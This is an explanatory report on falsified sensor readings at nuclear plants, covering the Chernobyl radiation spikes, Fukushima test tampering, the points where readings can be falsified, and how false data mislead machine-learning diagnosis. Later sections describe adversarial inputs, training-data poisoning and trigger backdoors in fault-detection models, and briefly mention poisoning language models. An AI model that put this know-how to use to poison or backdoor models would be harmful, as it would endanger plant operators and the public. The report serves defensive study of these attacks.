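#### Radio interference

Armies use powerful radars and jammers, which could have disturbed the detectors' electronics. Finnish researchers have produced false high readings in radiation sensors this way in limited tests. But Wood and colleagues note that readings spiked at some detectors and not at neighbouring ones, and that Ladyzhychi lies on a minor road with no obvious military use. They also note that monitoring networks in other parts of Ukraine with heavy fighting recorded no similar spikes.

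They consider it more plausible that military activity disrupted the base station's reception of the radio signals. This would explain why the spikes had no geographical pattern. It also fits the normal readings from Slavutych, a town whose detector has a backup cable connection. Slavutych is weak evidence, however, because its detector, like every other that never spiked, was offline when the highest peaks occurred. The paper also does not show how disruption could turn a reading into a much higher but still believable one, and its authors recommend experiments on how such a network responds to military activity.

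#### Falsified data

Reversemode argues that someone probably inserted the spikes into the data. The 63 spikes occurred at only 13 distinct times. Readings from groups of detectors many kilometres apart jumped at the same moment, while readings from others close to them did not. Zero Day reports that Santamarta thought tampering with the individual detectors or their radio signals would be too laborious, and that malicious code on the central server was more likely. In 2017, he had shown that an attacker could use weaknesses in a different make of wireless radiation monitor to simulate a leak.

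The simultaneous jumps are good evidence that the readings went wrong at a point they all passed through. They are weaker evidence of intent, because an accidental fault at the base station or in its software could also affect many detectors at once. Santamarta infers intent from the regularity of the patterns and calls the readings "plausibly fabricated". Nobody has produced malicious code, a server log or any other direct trace of an intruder.

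The start time is also uncertain. Reversemode dates the first spikes to 20:40 on 24 February, which looks suspicious because the regulator had announced ten minutes earlier that it had lost control of the site. Wood and colleagues put the first spike at 12:30, which would make the timing less suspicious.

#### What could have settled it

If disrupted reception or a falsified database caused the wrong readings, the detectors themselves measured normal radiation. Each detector stores its readings in its own memory, so comparing that memory with the published data would have shown whether the error arose inside the detector, as it would with direct interference, or later. Examining the server might then have shown whether anyone had altered the data.

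Nobody seems to have made either comparison. A detector stores 12,800 records before it overwrites the oldest, which is about 17 months of data at one record an hour. Reversemode knew of no attempt to recover the data and considers it too late. Ukrainian officials told Zero Day that Russian soldiers had taken hard drives from the computers. Some stations also had air filters that a laboratory could have tested for radioactive dust, but landmines made them dangerous to collect.

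It remains unknown whether the false readings were accidental and, if not, who was responsible. Zero Day describes possible motives for both Russia and Ukraine but presents them as speculation. The Ukrainian agency in charge of the zone said it would consider an investigation only after the war.

### Telling a fault from a forgery

An accidental fault rarely produces consistent false readings across different kinds of instruments. A stuck valve does not also cool the pipe behind it, and an evaporating reference column does not reduce the radiation in the building. At both Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the instruments together provided enough information to show that something was wrong. The difficulty was noticing the disagreement and deciding which instrument to believe.

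By contrast, the false readings Stuxnet supplied agreed with one another, because they were a complete set of values recorded during the same period of normal operation. But the machines kept breaking, which contradicted the readings. Someone walking through the hall might have heard a problem that the displays did not show.

Agreement between instruments therefore protects well against a single fault, moderately against a common-cause failure and poorly against an attacker who controls all the readings. How many readings an attacker would need to control depends on the plant. To hide a broken coolant pipe, for example, an attacker would have to falsify every reading that the break affects and keep the false readings consistent as the accident developed.

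Readings that disagree can still be the result of deliberate tampering. If someone did falsify the Chernobyl readings, they did it crudely, with spikes that experts found made no physical sense. The readings still alarmed people across Europe within minutes, while the experts' examination took months. An attacker who just wants to cause a scram, an evacuation or a panic only needs the false readings to be believed until someone acts on them.

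The incidents also differ in how well investigators could reconstruct them. At Three Mile Island, engineers could inspect the valve and the wiring of the light, and at Fukushima they could recalibrate the gauge. Deliberate falsification may leave no faulty part to find, in which case the best evidence is an independent copy of the original readings. At Chernobyl, the detectors held such a copy for a while, but nobody retrieved it.

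### How officials rate the threat now

The British government's annual National Risk Register describes the main emergencies that could affect the country. Pashby (2026), in *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*, reports that the 2025 edition treated a cyber attack on civil nuclear sites as a separate risk. The 2026 edition, published in July, combines it with physical attack under a single heading for malicious attacks by states. According to the new entry, AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and allows less skilled attackers to carry them out. This warning concerns attackers' use of AI, not a plant's own AI acting on false data.

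The register's scenario is milder than its heading suggests. EDF, which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, pointed out to Pashby that the register describes a plant interrupting normal operation until investigators have shown that its safety and security systems are unaffected, not a threat to safety. EDF has an interest in stressing this, but the scenario is realistic about how an attack on data could do harm. An intruder could disrupt a plant without damaging anything, because an operator that can no longer be sure its systems are sound may have to stop production while it checks them.

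Milmo (2026), in *AI-powered malware 'highly likely' to be used to hack UK infrastructure*, reports a more specific forecast from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre. In its annual review in November, the centre considered it "highly likely" that criminals or others will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. That category includes transport, food, health and finance as well as energy, so the forecast could come true without any attack on a nuclear plant. Ransomware also mainly locks up data, which the victim usually notices at once, so a rise in ransomware would be little evidence of the risk of quietly altered sensor readings.

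A smaller incident in the same article is more relevant here. Hackers had recently broken into supermarket refrigeration systems in several parts of Europe and raised temperatures to more than 50°C. Richard Horne, the centre's chief executive, cited these attacks as a warning that organisations should invest in their defences. A supermarket fridge lacks a reactor's protections, but the attackers changed a physical process through its controls, as Stuxnet did.

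Despite these warnings, Lackner and Zarka, whose January 2026 report drew on a workshop of 20 technical experts, state that no severe nuclear security incident has ever occurred. Their finding covers only deliberate acts, so it excludes Three Mile Island and Fukushima. It is compatible with Stuxnet if "severe" means a major release of radiation or a theft of nuclear material, since Stuxnet caused neither. But the record depends on investigators being able to recognise a deliberate act, and at Chernobyl in 2022 they lost most of the evidence that would have let them do so.

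## Where along the path can a reading be falsified?

The temperature of a pump motor becomes an electrical signal, then a number, a network message, a database entry and finally an input to a model. Someone could falsify the reading at any of these steps, or earlier, by changing the conditions around the sensor.

### The plant and the sensor

When government inspectors tested the containment of Fukushima Daiichi unit 1 for leaks in 1991 and 1992, staff already knew that it leaked too much. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff injected air during the tests, which lowered the measured leak rate to 0.12% a day. The limit was 0.45%, and the real rate was reportedly 2%. TEPCO says staff also blocked a pipe beyond a leaking valve.

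Staff had temporarily changed what the gauges measured, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the gauges themselves were faulty. Recalibrating them would therefore not have revealed the change. The evidence was in the valve positions and the blocked pipe, which staff could return to normal once the inspectors had left.

Tampering with the sensor itself also requires someone to be physically present. A vibration sensor glued too far from the bearing it should monitor picks up a weaker signal, which a model could misclassify as a sign of a healthy machine. Someone could also swap the sensor for another one. El-Khatib and Madani warn that data from a tampered or replaced sensor may directly misguide AI-based decisions. The containment fans at Arkansas Nuclear One are hard to reach, so few people could tamper with a sensor there or check it.

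Some attacks need no contact with the sensor. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) surveys experiments in which sound, light or radio waves made a device register a false value. All the cases openly published at that time came from laboratories, so they are weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve in a working plant. Such interference may leave no mark on the sensor afterwards.

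Calibration determines how a sensor's electrical output translates into degrees or bars. A technician can get it wrong by accident, and someone may be able to change a networked sensor's settings remotely. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) cites research on drones in which injected commands changed the sensors' operating modes and sampling rates. On a pump, too low a sampling rate would lose the high frequencies that reveal a failing bearing, even though the sensor was undamaged.

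Physical tampering usually leaves evidence, such as a broken seal or a serial number that doesn't match the records. A wrong calibration makes every reading wrong until staff discover it the next time they compare the sensor with a reference instrument.

### Firmware and suppliers

Whoever writes or updates a device's firmware, the software built into it, can change how the device calculates its readings without visiting the plant. *Cyber security in the nuclear industry* (Ayodeji, Mohamed and colleagues, 2023) describes the supply chain as one of the largest openings for cyber attacks on nuclear plants, because it involves so many companies around the world.

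A supplier can create a weakness unintentionally. El-Khatib and Madani give the example of manufacturers that write usernames and passwords directly into a device's source code. The plant often can't change such a password, and anyone who extracts it from one device can try it on others of the same model. Default passwords carry a similar risk until the owner changes them.

A fault can also spread from a sensor to the computer that reads it. Noori and Shepherd describe a published flaw in Bosch's sensor software that could let a malformed response from a fake or compromised sensor corrupt measurements and other data in the computer's memory.

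Plants often buy many sensors of the same model. If a bad update shifted all their readings by the same amount, the sensors would still agree with one another. This would be a common-cause failure, like the one that affected both water-level gauges at Fukushima. The update would not break any seals. Staff could compare the installed firmware with the supplier's original, but this would not reveal the fault if the original also contained it.

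### Links and gateways

A conventional wired sensor often sends its reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. A cut wire carries no current, so it is easy to tell apart from the lowest valid reading, which is 4 milliamps. To alter the reading less obviously, someone would need access to the cable or the equipment at either end.

Ayodeji and colleagues describe a control loop for the water level in a steam generator. The controller compares the measured level with a target and adjusts a valve. A converter turns the signals into network messages for the operator's screen, and researchers have reported successful attacks on converters of this type. If someone alters the reading at the converter, the screen is wrong but the valve still responds to the true level. If someone alters it at the sensor, both the screen and the valve's response are wrong, and nothing in the loop reveals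 the error. In either case, an AI model that takes its data from the network receives the same false reading as the operator.

An attacker within range of a radio link can try to block messages, or forge them if the link is poorly protected, without having to reach a cable. Changing a reading in transit leaves the sensor's own memory correct, if it has one, so comparing the received reading with the stored one can expose the change. Investigators apparently never made that comparison at Chernobyl.

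A gateway collects readings from many sensors, so one administrator's login can give control over all of them. An intruder who controls the gateway could alter several readings together and keep them consistent. Gateways and controllers also lose information in normal operation. *Demonstration of Quantum-Secure Communications in a Nuclear Reactor* (Gkouliaras, Theos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that samples a sensor every millisecond but reports only every 100 milliseconds. It discards 99 of every 100 values, which could include a brief real spike.

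Attackers with access to a central system can disconnect many sensors, as a case in Spain shows. The Record's *Spanish police arrest two accused of hacking radioactivity alert system* describes a national network of 800 radiation sensors, whose control centre collects readings and sends orders to the sensors. In 2021, attackers got into the centre's computers, deleted the network's management software and, over two months, cut off more than 300 sensors. Police later arrested two former employees of the company that maintained the network, according to INCIBE's *Cyberattack on Radioactivity Alert Network* (2022), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute.

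The Spanish attack removed readings but is not known to have changed any, so it harmed availability more than integrity. If the police are right, the attackers once had legitimate access, as the staff at Fukushima Daiichi did. Ayodeji and colleagues point out that insiders can easily bypass firewalls and data diodes because they already have permission to be on the other side.

### Stored and cleaned data

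A historian is a database that records a plant's readings over time. Predictive maintenance models often use this data, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries. Someone who alters the historian can make a worn pump appear to have been running normally for months, and any model that later trains on those records will learn from the false data.

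The historian can also be part of the live path. At PUR-1, Theos and colleagues send readings from the reactor's controller to a historian, which forwards them to the digital twin. A change made in the historian could therefore affect current readings as well as old ones.

Changing stored data requires an account with permission to edit the database, which some employees and suppliers need for their work. CISA advises owners to control who can view or modify the data, including AI suppliers with remote access. Read access is also a risk, because an attacker can learn from the records what normal operation looks like. An access log or an unaltered backup can reveal a change, but only if someone checks it. Dawn reports that TEPCO discovered falsified cooling-water data from the late 1980s at Fukushima Daiichi, and that the government then ordered the company to review its past records.

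Software usually cleans the data before they reach a model. Theos and colleagues found noise, outliers and missing values in PUR-1's operating data, which many AI models handle poorly. Their software filters the signals and fills gaps by interpolation, estimating each missing value from its neighbours. Other programs, called data adapters, then check and reformat the data for each model.

Each of these steps can remove real information. If software averages 60 one-second readings into one value per minute, a one-second jump of 60°C raises that value by only 1°C. A filter that deletes outliers can do more harm, because the first sign of an accident may be an outlier. A badly designed filter could automatically discard readings like the high core temperatures that managers mistakenly dismissed at Three Mile Island.

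Anyone who can edit the cleaning software can introduce errors into the readings, deliberately or by accident. If the plant keeps the raw readings and a history of changes to the software, staff can rerun an earlier version on the raw readings and compare the results. The database at PUR-1 stores each signal's units, sampling rate and time of measurement, and links it to the component that produced it and the programs that use it. Engineers who find a bad reading can therefore trace which models received it.

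### Eight forms of false data

Suppose a sensor reports a motor's temperature once a minute. The true values over eight minutes are 60, 61, 60, 61, 63, 66, 69 and 72°C, and staff receive an alert at 70°C. The software's range check rejects any value outside 20 to 90°C, and its rate-of-change check rejects any value that differs by more than 5°C from the one before. The readings are false from minute five onward.

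| Form | What happens | Minutes 5 to 8 (°C) | Caught by the two checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | Nothing | 63, 66, 69, 72 | No |
| Offset | Every value is 8°C too low | 55, 58, 61, 64 | Rate check, at minute 5 only |
| Slow drift | The error grows by 1°C a minute | 62, 64, 66, 68 | No |
| Scaling | Every value is 10% too low | 56.7, 59.4, 62.1, 64.8 | No |
| Frozen value | The last true value repeats | 61, 61, 61, 61 | No |
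| Replay | Minutes 3 and 4 play twice | 60, 61, 60, 61 | No |
| Delay | Values arrive two minutes late | 60, 61, 63, 66 | No |
| Added noise | Values jump up and down at random | 67, 61, 73, 66 | Rate check, every minute |
| Dropout | No values arrive | None | No, there is nothing to check |

The true temperature sets off the alert at minute eight. Of the false versions, only the noisy one reaches 70°C, and it does so a minute too early.

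The range check catches none of the eight forms. It is better suited to cruder faults, such as a sensor stuck at zero, which *ChainGuards* (2026) lists among common sensor errors. The rate check catches the noise, but it catches the offset only because the error is large and starts suddenly. An offset of 4°C would pass the rate check and still keep the final reading at 68°C, below the alert.

A stricter rate check, with a limit of 2°C a minute, would reject the true readings from minute six onwards and still pass the slow drift.

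A separate check for missing values easily detects dropout. But if the software fills the gap with the last known value, the dropout becomes a frozen reading of 61°C. Ayodeji and colleagues note that missing readings can force a controller to rely on stored values. They also cite a 2009 study of a chemical reactor by Huang and colleagues, in which blocking data alone had relatively little effect on the reactor's steady state but could have a significant effect when combined with false values.

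Most of these forms also occur by accident. An ageing sensor and a patient attacker can produce the same slow drift, and the chart alone may not show which is responsible. A repeating loop of old readings is much harder to explain as a fault.

Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, used real data from the PUR-1 reactor to imitate a replay during a scram. They repeated 20 seconds of readings from steady operation five times, so for 100 seconds the altered signals showed the reactor still at power while it was shutting down. They classify a recording that plays only once as a delay, not a replay. An attacker needs enough access to record readings and later replace them, but doesn't need to understand the plant.

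### What networked sensors change

The deception at Fukushima Daiichi in the 1990s did not depend on networked sensors, so using conventional instruments does not rule out falsified data. The main difference with IIoT is that falsifying many readings can take less effort. Someone tampering with 50 wired gauges may have to visit each one, whereas a stolen password for a remote management system could give access to 50 networked sensors at once.

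IIoT sensors have several features that older gauges mostly lacked, including remote management. They also need frequent updates, each of which could introduce a fault. Many communicate by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, mobile networks or satellite. CISA adds that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work.

Lackner and Zarka warn about replacement parts with unlabelled networking. These parts are a particular problem because a security team can't monitor or update a radio it doesn't know about.

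IIoT can also make falsification harder. El-Khatib and Madani expect these sensors to supplement a plant's existing control systems, not replace them. Where a wired gauge and a wireless sensor measure the same thing, an attacker has to falsify both and make them agree. This protection is missing where the wireless sensor is the only source of regular readings.

### What encryption and signatures can prove

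Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key. A digital signature or authentication tag is a short code calculated from the message and a secret key, and it no longer matches if someone changes the message in transit. These methods protect a reading only after a device applies them.

Gkouliaras and colleagues tested very strong encryption at PUR-1. They used quantum key distribution, which creates secret keys from single particles of light. Eavesdropping disturbs the particles and can therefore be detected. The system encrypted 2,000 live reactor signals and sent them through up to 82 kilometres of optical fibre, or 140 kilometres with a method that uses fewer keys. But a computer encrypted the readings only after fetching them from the reactor's controller, so any error in the sensor, its cable or the controller would already have been in the data. The NRC had proposed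 cryptographic protection in 2010, but the researchers wrote in 2025 that no power plant had yet put it into practice.

Noori and Shepherd start the protection much closer to the sensor. In their prototype, a dedicated circuit reads an accelerometer, encrypts each sample and adds a tag. The processor accepts a sample only if the tag is correct, so software along the way cannot alter it undetected. The process takes about 52 millionths of a second. However, the protection expands each four-byte measurement to 24 bytes and roughly triples the whole system's estimated power consumption, from 118 to 368 milliwatts. The extra power use would be a serious drawback for a battery-powered sensor, although a purpose-built chip might use less than the prototype.

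The circuit also numbers the samples so that the processor can reject replays. The numbers show their order but not their age, so the processor still accepts samples that arrive late but in the right order. The design relies on the accelerometer and its wiring being trustworthy. Noori and Shepherd explicitly exclude physical attacks on the sensor and manipulation of the quantity it measures.

No cryptographic method can close that gap alone. *Sensor Security* (2022) explains that heat, pressure and vibration are not encrypted, so a sensor cannot distinguish a real physical signal from a fake one. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen conclude that "there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself". If the motor in the earlier example is at 72°C and a miscalibrated sensor reads 64°C, the system will encrypt and deliver the wrong reading, then correctly confirm that nobody has changed it since. At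 Fukushima Daiichi, signed readings would still have shown a leak of 0.12% a day.

*Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain* (Saito, 2025) describes sensors that show signs of physical tampering and sign their readings. The sensors also link the readings in hash chains, in which each record contains a digital fingerprint of earlier ones. If someone changes an old reading, its fingerprint no longer matches, which would help protect a historian. A tamper-evident case can show that someone opened a sensor, but it may not reveal that someone moved the sensor or heated the pipe beside it.

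Signatures can still help investigators trace a false reading. If the signature is valid and nobody has stolen the key, the error arose before the device signed the reading. At Chernobyl, if each detector had signed its own readings and someone elsewhere had kept a copy, investigators could have determined whether the spikes began in the detectors or later.

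## How do false readings mislead a machine-learning model?

An operator who knows that a gauge reads 8°C too low can add the 8 back, but the effect of the same error on a trained model's output is hard to predict from its size. The model combines many readings into one answer, such as "healthy" or "worn bearing", so the error may change nothing or may change the whole diagnosis. The confidence percentage that often accompanies the answer reflects how the readings compare with the model's training data, not whether they are true. Replacing a faulty sensor also won't repair a model that was trained on its false readings.

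### Plausible readings and confident mistakes

Imagine a model that diagnoses a pump from two readings, the bearing temperature T in °C and the vibration v in millimetres per second. In its training data, healthy pumps run at about 60°C and 2 mm/s, and worn ones at about 80°C and 6 mm/s. From these examples it has learned a score:

s = 0.2 × (T − 70) + (v − 4)

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into the probability that the pump is worn. In every row of the table, the pump really is worn.

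| Readings the model receives | Score | Probability of wear | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80°C and 6 mm/s, both true | +4 | 98% | Worn |
| 60°C and 2 mm/s, both false | −4 | 2% | Healthy |
| 80°C true, vibration frozen at 2 mm/s | 0 | 50% | Undecided |
| 80°C true, vibration sensor dead at 0 mm/s | −2 | 12% | Healthy |

A running pump always vibrates, so a technician would take the zero vibration reading in the last row to mean that the sensor is broken. The model still gives an 88% probability that the pump is healthy, because its formula returns a probability for any pair of numbers, including pairs that no running pump has ever produced.

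The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) has been developing an AI operator support system since 2022 that is meant to diagnose abnormal events early, predict how they will develop and suggest what to do. Chae, Kim and Koo (2024), in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System*, warn that the system could endanger a plant by giving operators a wrong diagnosis with high confidence. A separate module first screens the signals, passing on data that resemble its training data and trying to reconstruct data that don't. Such a module might well catch the dead sensor, but it would pass on the two false values in the second row because they are typical of a healthy pump.

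### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a trained model give a wrong output. Szegedy and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2013, using images with changes too small for people to see.

Suppose the pump above is in the early stages of wear, with a temperature of 72°C and vibration of 4.2 mm/s. The model puts the probability of wear at 65%. If the temperature reading is 2°C too low and the vibration reading is 0.3 mm/s too low, the probability falls to 48% and the diagnosis changes to "healthy". If the temperature reading is still 2°C too low but the vibration reading is 0.3 mm/s too high, the probability is 62% and the diagnosis stands, so the direction of the errors matters as well as their size.

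With only two sensors, changes this small mislead the model only in borderline cases. An attacker can move the output further when the model has more inputs. If a model adds up 100 inputs with equal weight, and each can shift by one unit without anyone noticing, random shifts mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 10, while an attacker who shifts every input in the same direction can move it by 100.

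Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, tested four models of a simulated heat exchanger. Each model predicts pressure and flow throughout the exchanger from 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat entering at 100 points along the wall. All four had errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on ordinary test data. The researchers then replaced one to ten inputs with plausible false values chosen to do the most damage. The worst errors ranged from 37% to 63%, depending on the model.

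| Model | Effective number of sensitive inputs | Predictions moved by over 30%: 1 false input | 3 false inputs | 10 false inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |

The second column is a measure that Roy and colleagues introduced. If g₁ is how strongly the output responds to the first input, g₂ to the second, and so on, the effective number is

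(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)² / (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

This measure equals 1 if only one input matters and 102 if all of them matter equally. A low number means an attacker needs to control few inputs, but the effect also depends on how much the model's output changes in response. POD-DeepONet depends almost entirely on one input, yet three false values affected it much less than they affected S-DeepONet. It builds every prediction from 32 fixed patterns, which limits how wrong it can be.

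These results somewhat overstate the models' flaws. Roy and colleagues measured how far the false inputs moved each prediction from the model's own answer to the true inputs, and a perfect model's predictions would have moved too. Pressure loss from friction grows roughly with the square of flow speed, so a speed reading that is 10% too high should raise the calculated loss by about 21%. They also prove that an accurate model must share the sensitivities of the system it imitates. S-DeepONet's weakness looks more like a flaw in the model itself, which processes the 100 heat readings in order and lets the last few have an outsized influence on the result.

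The false values were also plausible, but the errors could be large. False temperatures for the incoming fluid could fall anywhere in a 34°C range, and a second thermometer on the same pipe would reveal an error of even half that size.

The attacks that were hardest to detect did not cause the largest errors. Every successful attack on a single input passed a standard statistical check on the model's output, but none moved the prediction by more than 40%. With three or more false inputs, at most 28% of the attacks passed the check.

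Random false values succeeded in fewer than 9% of cases, which suggests that ordinary sensor faults would rarely do as much harm as deliberate changes. However, a random choice is usually one of the 100 heat readings, and for three of the four models, every successful single-input attack used one of the two readings for the incoming fluid. Those are the sensors to protect first, and an accidental fault in one of them could do as much damage as a deliberate change.

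Small changes can mislead a model if they affect every input at once. In *Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks*, Spirito, Kerby and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to recognise 12 plant conditions in data from a simulator of a pressurised water reactor. The network was right 87% of the time. They then changed the inputs by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A one-step attack cut the accuracy to 58%, and an attack that refined the changes over many steps cut it to 32%.

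The defence tested was adversarial training, which adds altered examples with the correct labels to the training data. It raised accuracy under the two attacks to 74% and 38%, with no loss on ordinary data. The 38% figure is more relevant because a capable attacker would choose the stronger method, so adversarial training may need to be combined with other defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) uses a simulated chemical plant to compare five defences against six attacks, and proposes a strategy that combines several of the defences.

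Small errors in sensor readings can also mislead a model that stands in for an instrument. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020) describes a model that estimates how much fuel enters an engine. In one example, input changes no larger than normal sensor noise raised the model's error from 4% to 15%.

### What the attacker has to know

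Spirito and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the model, so their figures are close to a worst case. Chae and colleagues thought an attacker was highly unlikely to know that much about nuclear software and excluded this case. They planned to test evasion attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs and looks for the smallest input change that alters a diagnosis. They also planned to try adversarial training and two other defences.

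Chae and colleagues reported a pilot analysis of which readings most influence the diagnosis of three simulated emergencies. For a loss of coolant, the influence was fairly evenly spread. For an excess steam demand, in which too much steam leaves the steam generators, one peak stood out, so false data at that point might do the most harm. They concluded that the work "highlighted the feasibility of inducing misdiagnosis", but the evidence is limited because they did not report the size of the changes, any loss of accuracy or any measured benefit from a defence.

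The same doubt applies outside the nuclear industry. *Black box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems*, a paper on rotating machinery, criticises earlier research for unrealistic assumptions about what attackers know.

The attacker in the heat exchanger test needs less, but must still know the sensors' types and ranges, be able to submit inputs to the model and see the results, and have some way to corrupt readings before they reach the model. This could be an insider or an intruder with a copy of the model. El-Khatib and Madani warn that someone who queries a model often enough can build a working copy and test false readings on it offline. The attacker would still have to get those readings into the live feed. Roy and colleagues tailored each attack to one set of operating conditions, so an attacker might have to keep recalculating as the plant's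 conditions change.

### Early faults learned as normal

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the error persists in the model. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) separates untargeted attacks, which make a model worse in general, from targeted ones, which change its answers only in chosen cases. Training a model to classify the first signs of a fault as normal would be targeted poisoning. The model could still score well on a test that used mostly data from healthy equipment.

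The effect of false training readings depends on the model. Suppose an anomaly detector learns from 1,000 vibration records of a healthy pump, all at about 2 mm/s, and sets its alarm at the level that only the top 1% reach. If someone replaces 20 records with readings of 5 mm/s, the alarm level rises to 5 mm/s, and a worn bearing vibrating at 4.5 mm/s doesn't trigger it. If a model instead sets its limit halfway between the healthy-pump average and a worn-pump average of 6 mm/s, the same 20 false readings raise the limit only from 4.00 to 4.03 mm/s.

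The same thing can happen without an attacker. If the pump was already wearing out when staff recorded its "healthy" baseline, the detector learns to treat the wear as normal. Operators at Three Mile Island had similarly grown used to a hot pipe behind the relief valve.

El-Khatib and Madani worry that someone could hide serious wear from operators by manipulating sensor logs or a supplier's maintenance data before a model is trained, an attack known as poisoning. They rely on general research such as that of Biggio and colleagues, who demonstrated poisoning against support vector machines, one of the three model types in the VIPER tool at Salem. Spirito and colleagues set out to test a form of targeted poisoning but did not complete the experiment. The threat is credible, but its size for nuclear sensor data is unknown.

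It is also unclear how much data an attacker would have to corrupt. A 2025 finding that a nearly constant number of samples can poison a language model, however large its training set, may not hold for models that learn from sensor data. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) poisoned fault-detection models by corrupting 10% of the training data. In a year of continuous readings, that would be more than five weeks of data.

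For rare faults, altering far less than 10% of the data may be enough to mislead the model. Some faults at Salem happened only once in 11 years. Relabelling such a fault's only episode as healthy would remove everything the model could have learned about it from the plant's own records.

### Backdoors in a supplier's model

Jean and Kuniyilh's attack was a backdoor, a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, appears in its input. The model then gives the answer the attacker chose.

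Spirito and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model trained on their reactor simulator. The model labelled 4% of the data containing the trigger as a feedwater pump trip before the attack and 98% afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary data rose slightly, from 79% to 83%, so anyone comparing the two versions on accuracy alone would have chosen the compromised one. After retraining on clean data, the model labelled only 6% of the data containing the trigger as a pump trip.

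The model was also trained to label data containing the trigger as normal operation, which is more dangerous because it could hide a real fault. This worked almost every time, but the original model had already labelled 89% of the same data as normal, so the training made only a small difference.

A company that trains models for a plant would be well placed to insert a backdoor. In the scenario of *BadTime* (2025), a customer sends its data to an outside training service that the attacker controls. Once the model is in use, the attacker triggers the backdoor by writing a short pattern into a few sensor inputs. *TimeGuard* (2026) calls this scenario less practical because it requires full control over training, and unrealistic because it requires control over all the inputs. But a supplier that trains the model does control the training, and *BadTime* assumes that the attacker reaches only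 a few inputs of the finished model.

The attacker still needs access to both the supplier and the plant's sensor feed. An attacker could instead edit the finished model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but Yockey (2023) points out that this takes considerable knowledge of the model and can have unintended results.

Retraining the model on trusted data is a promising remedy if the plant has such data and the supplier allows changes to the model. Spirito and colleagues also advise developers to keep earlier versions of the model so that they can restore one from before a breach.

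### A digital twin that follows the false reading

A digital twin predicts what each sensor should read and compares the prediction with the actual reading. The difference is called the residual. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Digital Twin Degradation*, point out that manipulated data can make a twin diverge from the physical process, and they use the resulting inconsistencies to detect attacks. But many twins also correct themselves towards the readings, because small errors in their predictions would otherwise build up. If the readings are false, the correction makes the twin wrong and removes the residual that would have revealed the problem.

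Suppose a motor stays at 70°C and its digital twin starts at the same temperature, but a falsified sensor reading suddenly drops to 62°C. At each update, the twin moves a quarter of the way toward the reading, so the residual (the difference between the two) shrinks from 8°C to 6°C, then to 4.5°C. After ten updates, the residual is less than 0.5°C and the twin is about 7.5°C too low. An alarm set at a residual of 5°C would catch the initial jump. If the reading instead drifts down by 0.5°C per update, the residual never exceeds 2°C, so the alarm doesn't go off even as the twin's error keeps growing.

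A false reading can distort more than a twin's estimate of the current temperature. If a faulty sensor makes a motor seem too cool, the twin might raise its estimate of how well the cooling fan works. After staff replaced the sensor, the twin would keep predicting temperatures that were too low until it had relearned the fan's performance. This argument is based on the arithmetic of self-correction, not an experiment on a reactor's twin, so how quickly a real one would go wrong is an open question. Letting the twin recalibrate only on readings that staff have checked should reduce the risk, but would make it slower to reflect real changes in the plant.

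A digital twin contaminated by false readings is a particular problem where it also fills in missing measurements, as at PUR-1, because the substitute values would be wrong too.

Several twins may also work together. *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems* describes an experimental reactor control system with two twins of the whole plant and two of individual components. Researchers attacked its training data, live data and models, and found that a version designed by hand and one designed largely by software were about equally resilient. Yockey notes that false data can spread from one twin to another, but that using several models can limit the damage. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the twins share sensors, because twins with separate sensors can expose each other's errors, but those that receive the same false reading are likely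 to make the same mistake.

### Why abnormal states are the weak point

Real faults make up a tiny share of a plant's data. At one reading a minute, a sensor produces about 5.3 million readings in ten years. A two-day fault accounts for 2,880 of them, or 0.05%. A model that labeled every reading "healthy" would be right 99.95% of the time but would never find the fault.

Simulators can supply more examples, but their data differ slightly from a real plant's. Cho and Lee warn in *Robust Abnormality Diagnosis Model Considering Nuclear Power Plants Data Trends* that a model may therefore perform worse on a real plant.

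A model can also learn misleading patterns from simulator data. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Nuclear Power Plant Fault Diagnosis Using Adversarial Debiasing*, Shin, Kim and Koo (2026) deliberately trained a model on data in which every normal example came from the beginning of the reactor core's life and every example of a broken feedwater pipe came from the middle. The model partly learned to recognise the age of the core instead of the break. On a test set that included breaks at the beginning of core life, it was right 86.7% of the time and missed about one in six of those early breaks. A training method that penalised the model for relying on the core's age raised its accuracy to 97.6%, but the model still missed about one in eleven early breaks.

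Nobody had falsified any readings in that test, but this kind of shortcut would help an attacker. The attacker might change the diagnosis by altering readings that reveal the core's age, while leaving those that show the break unchanged.

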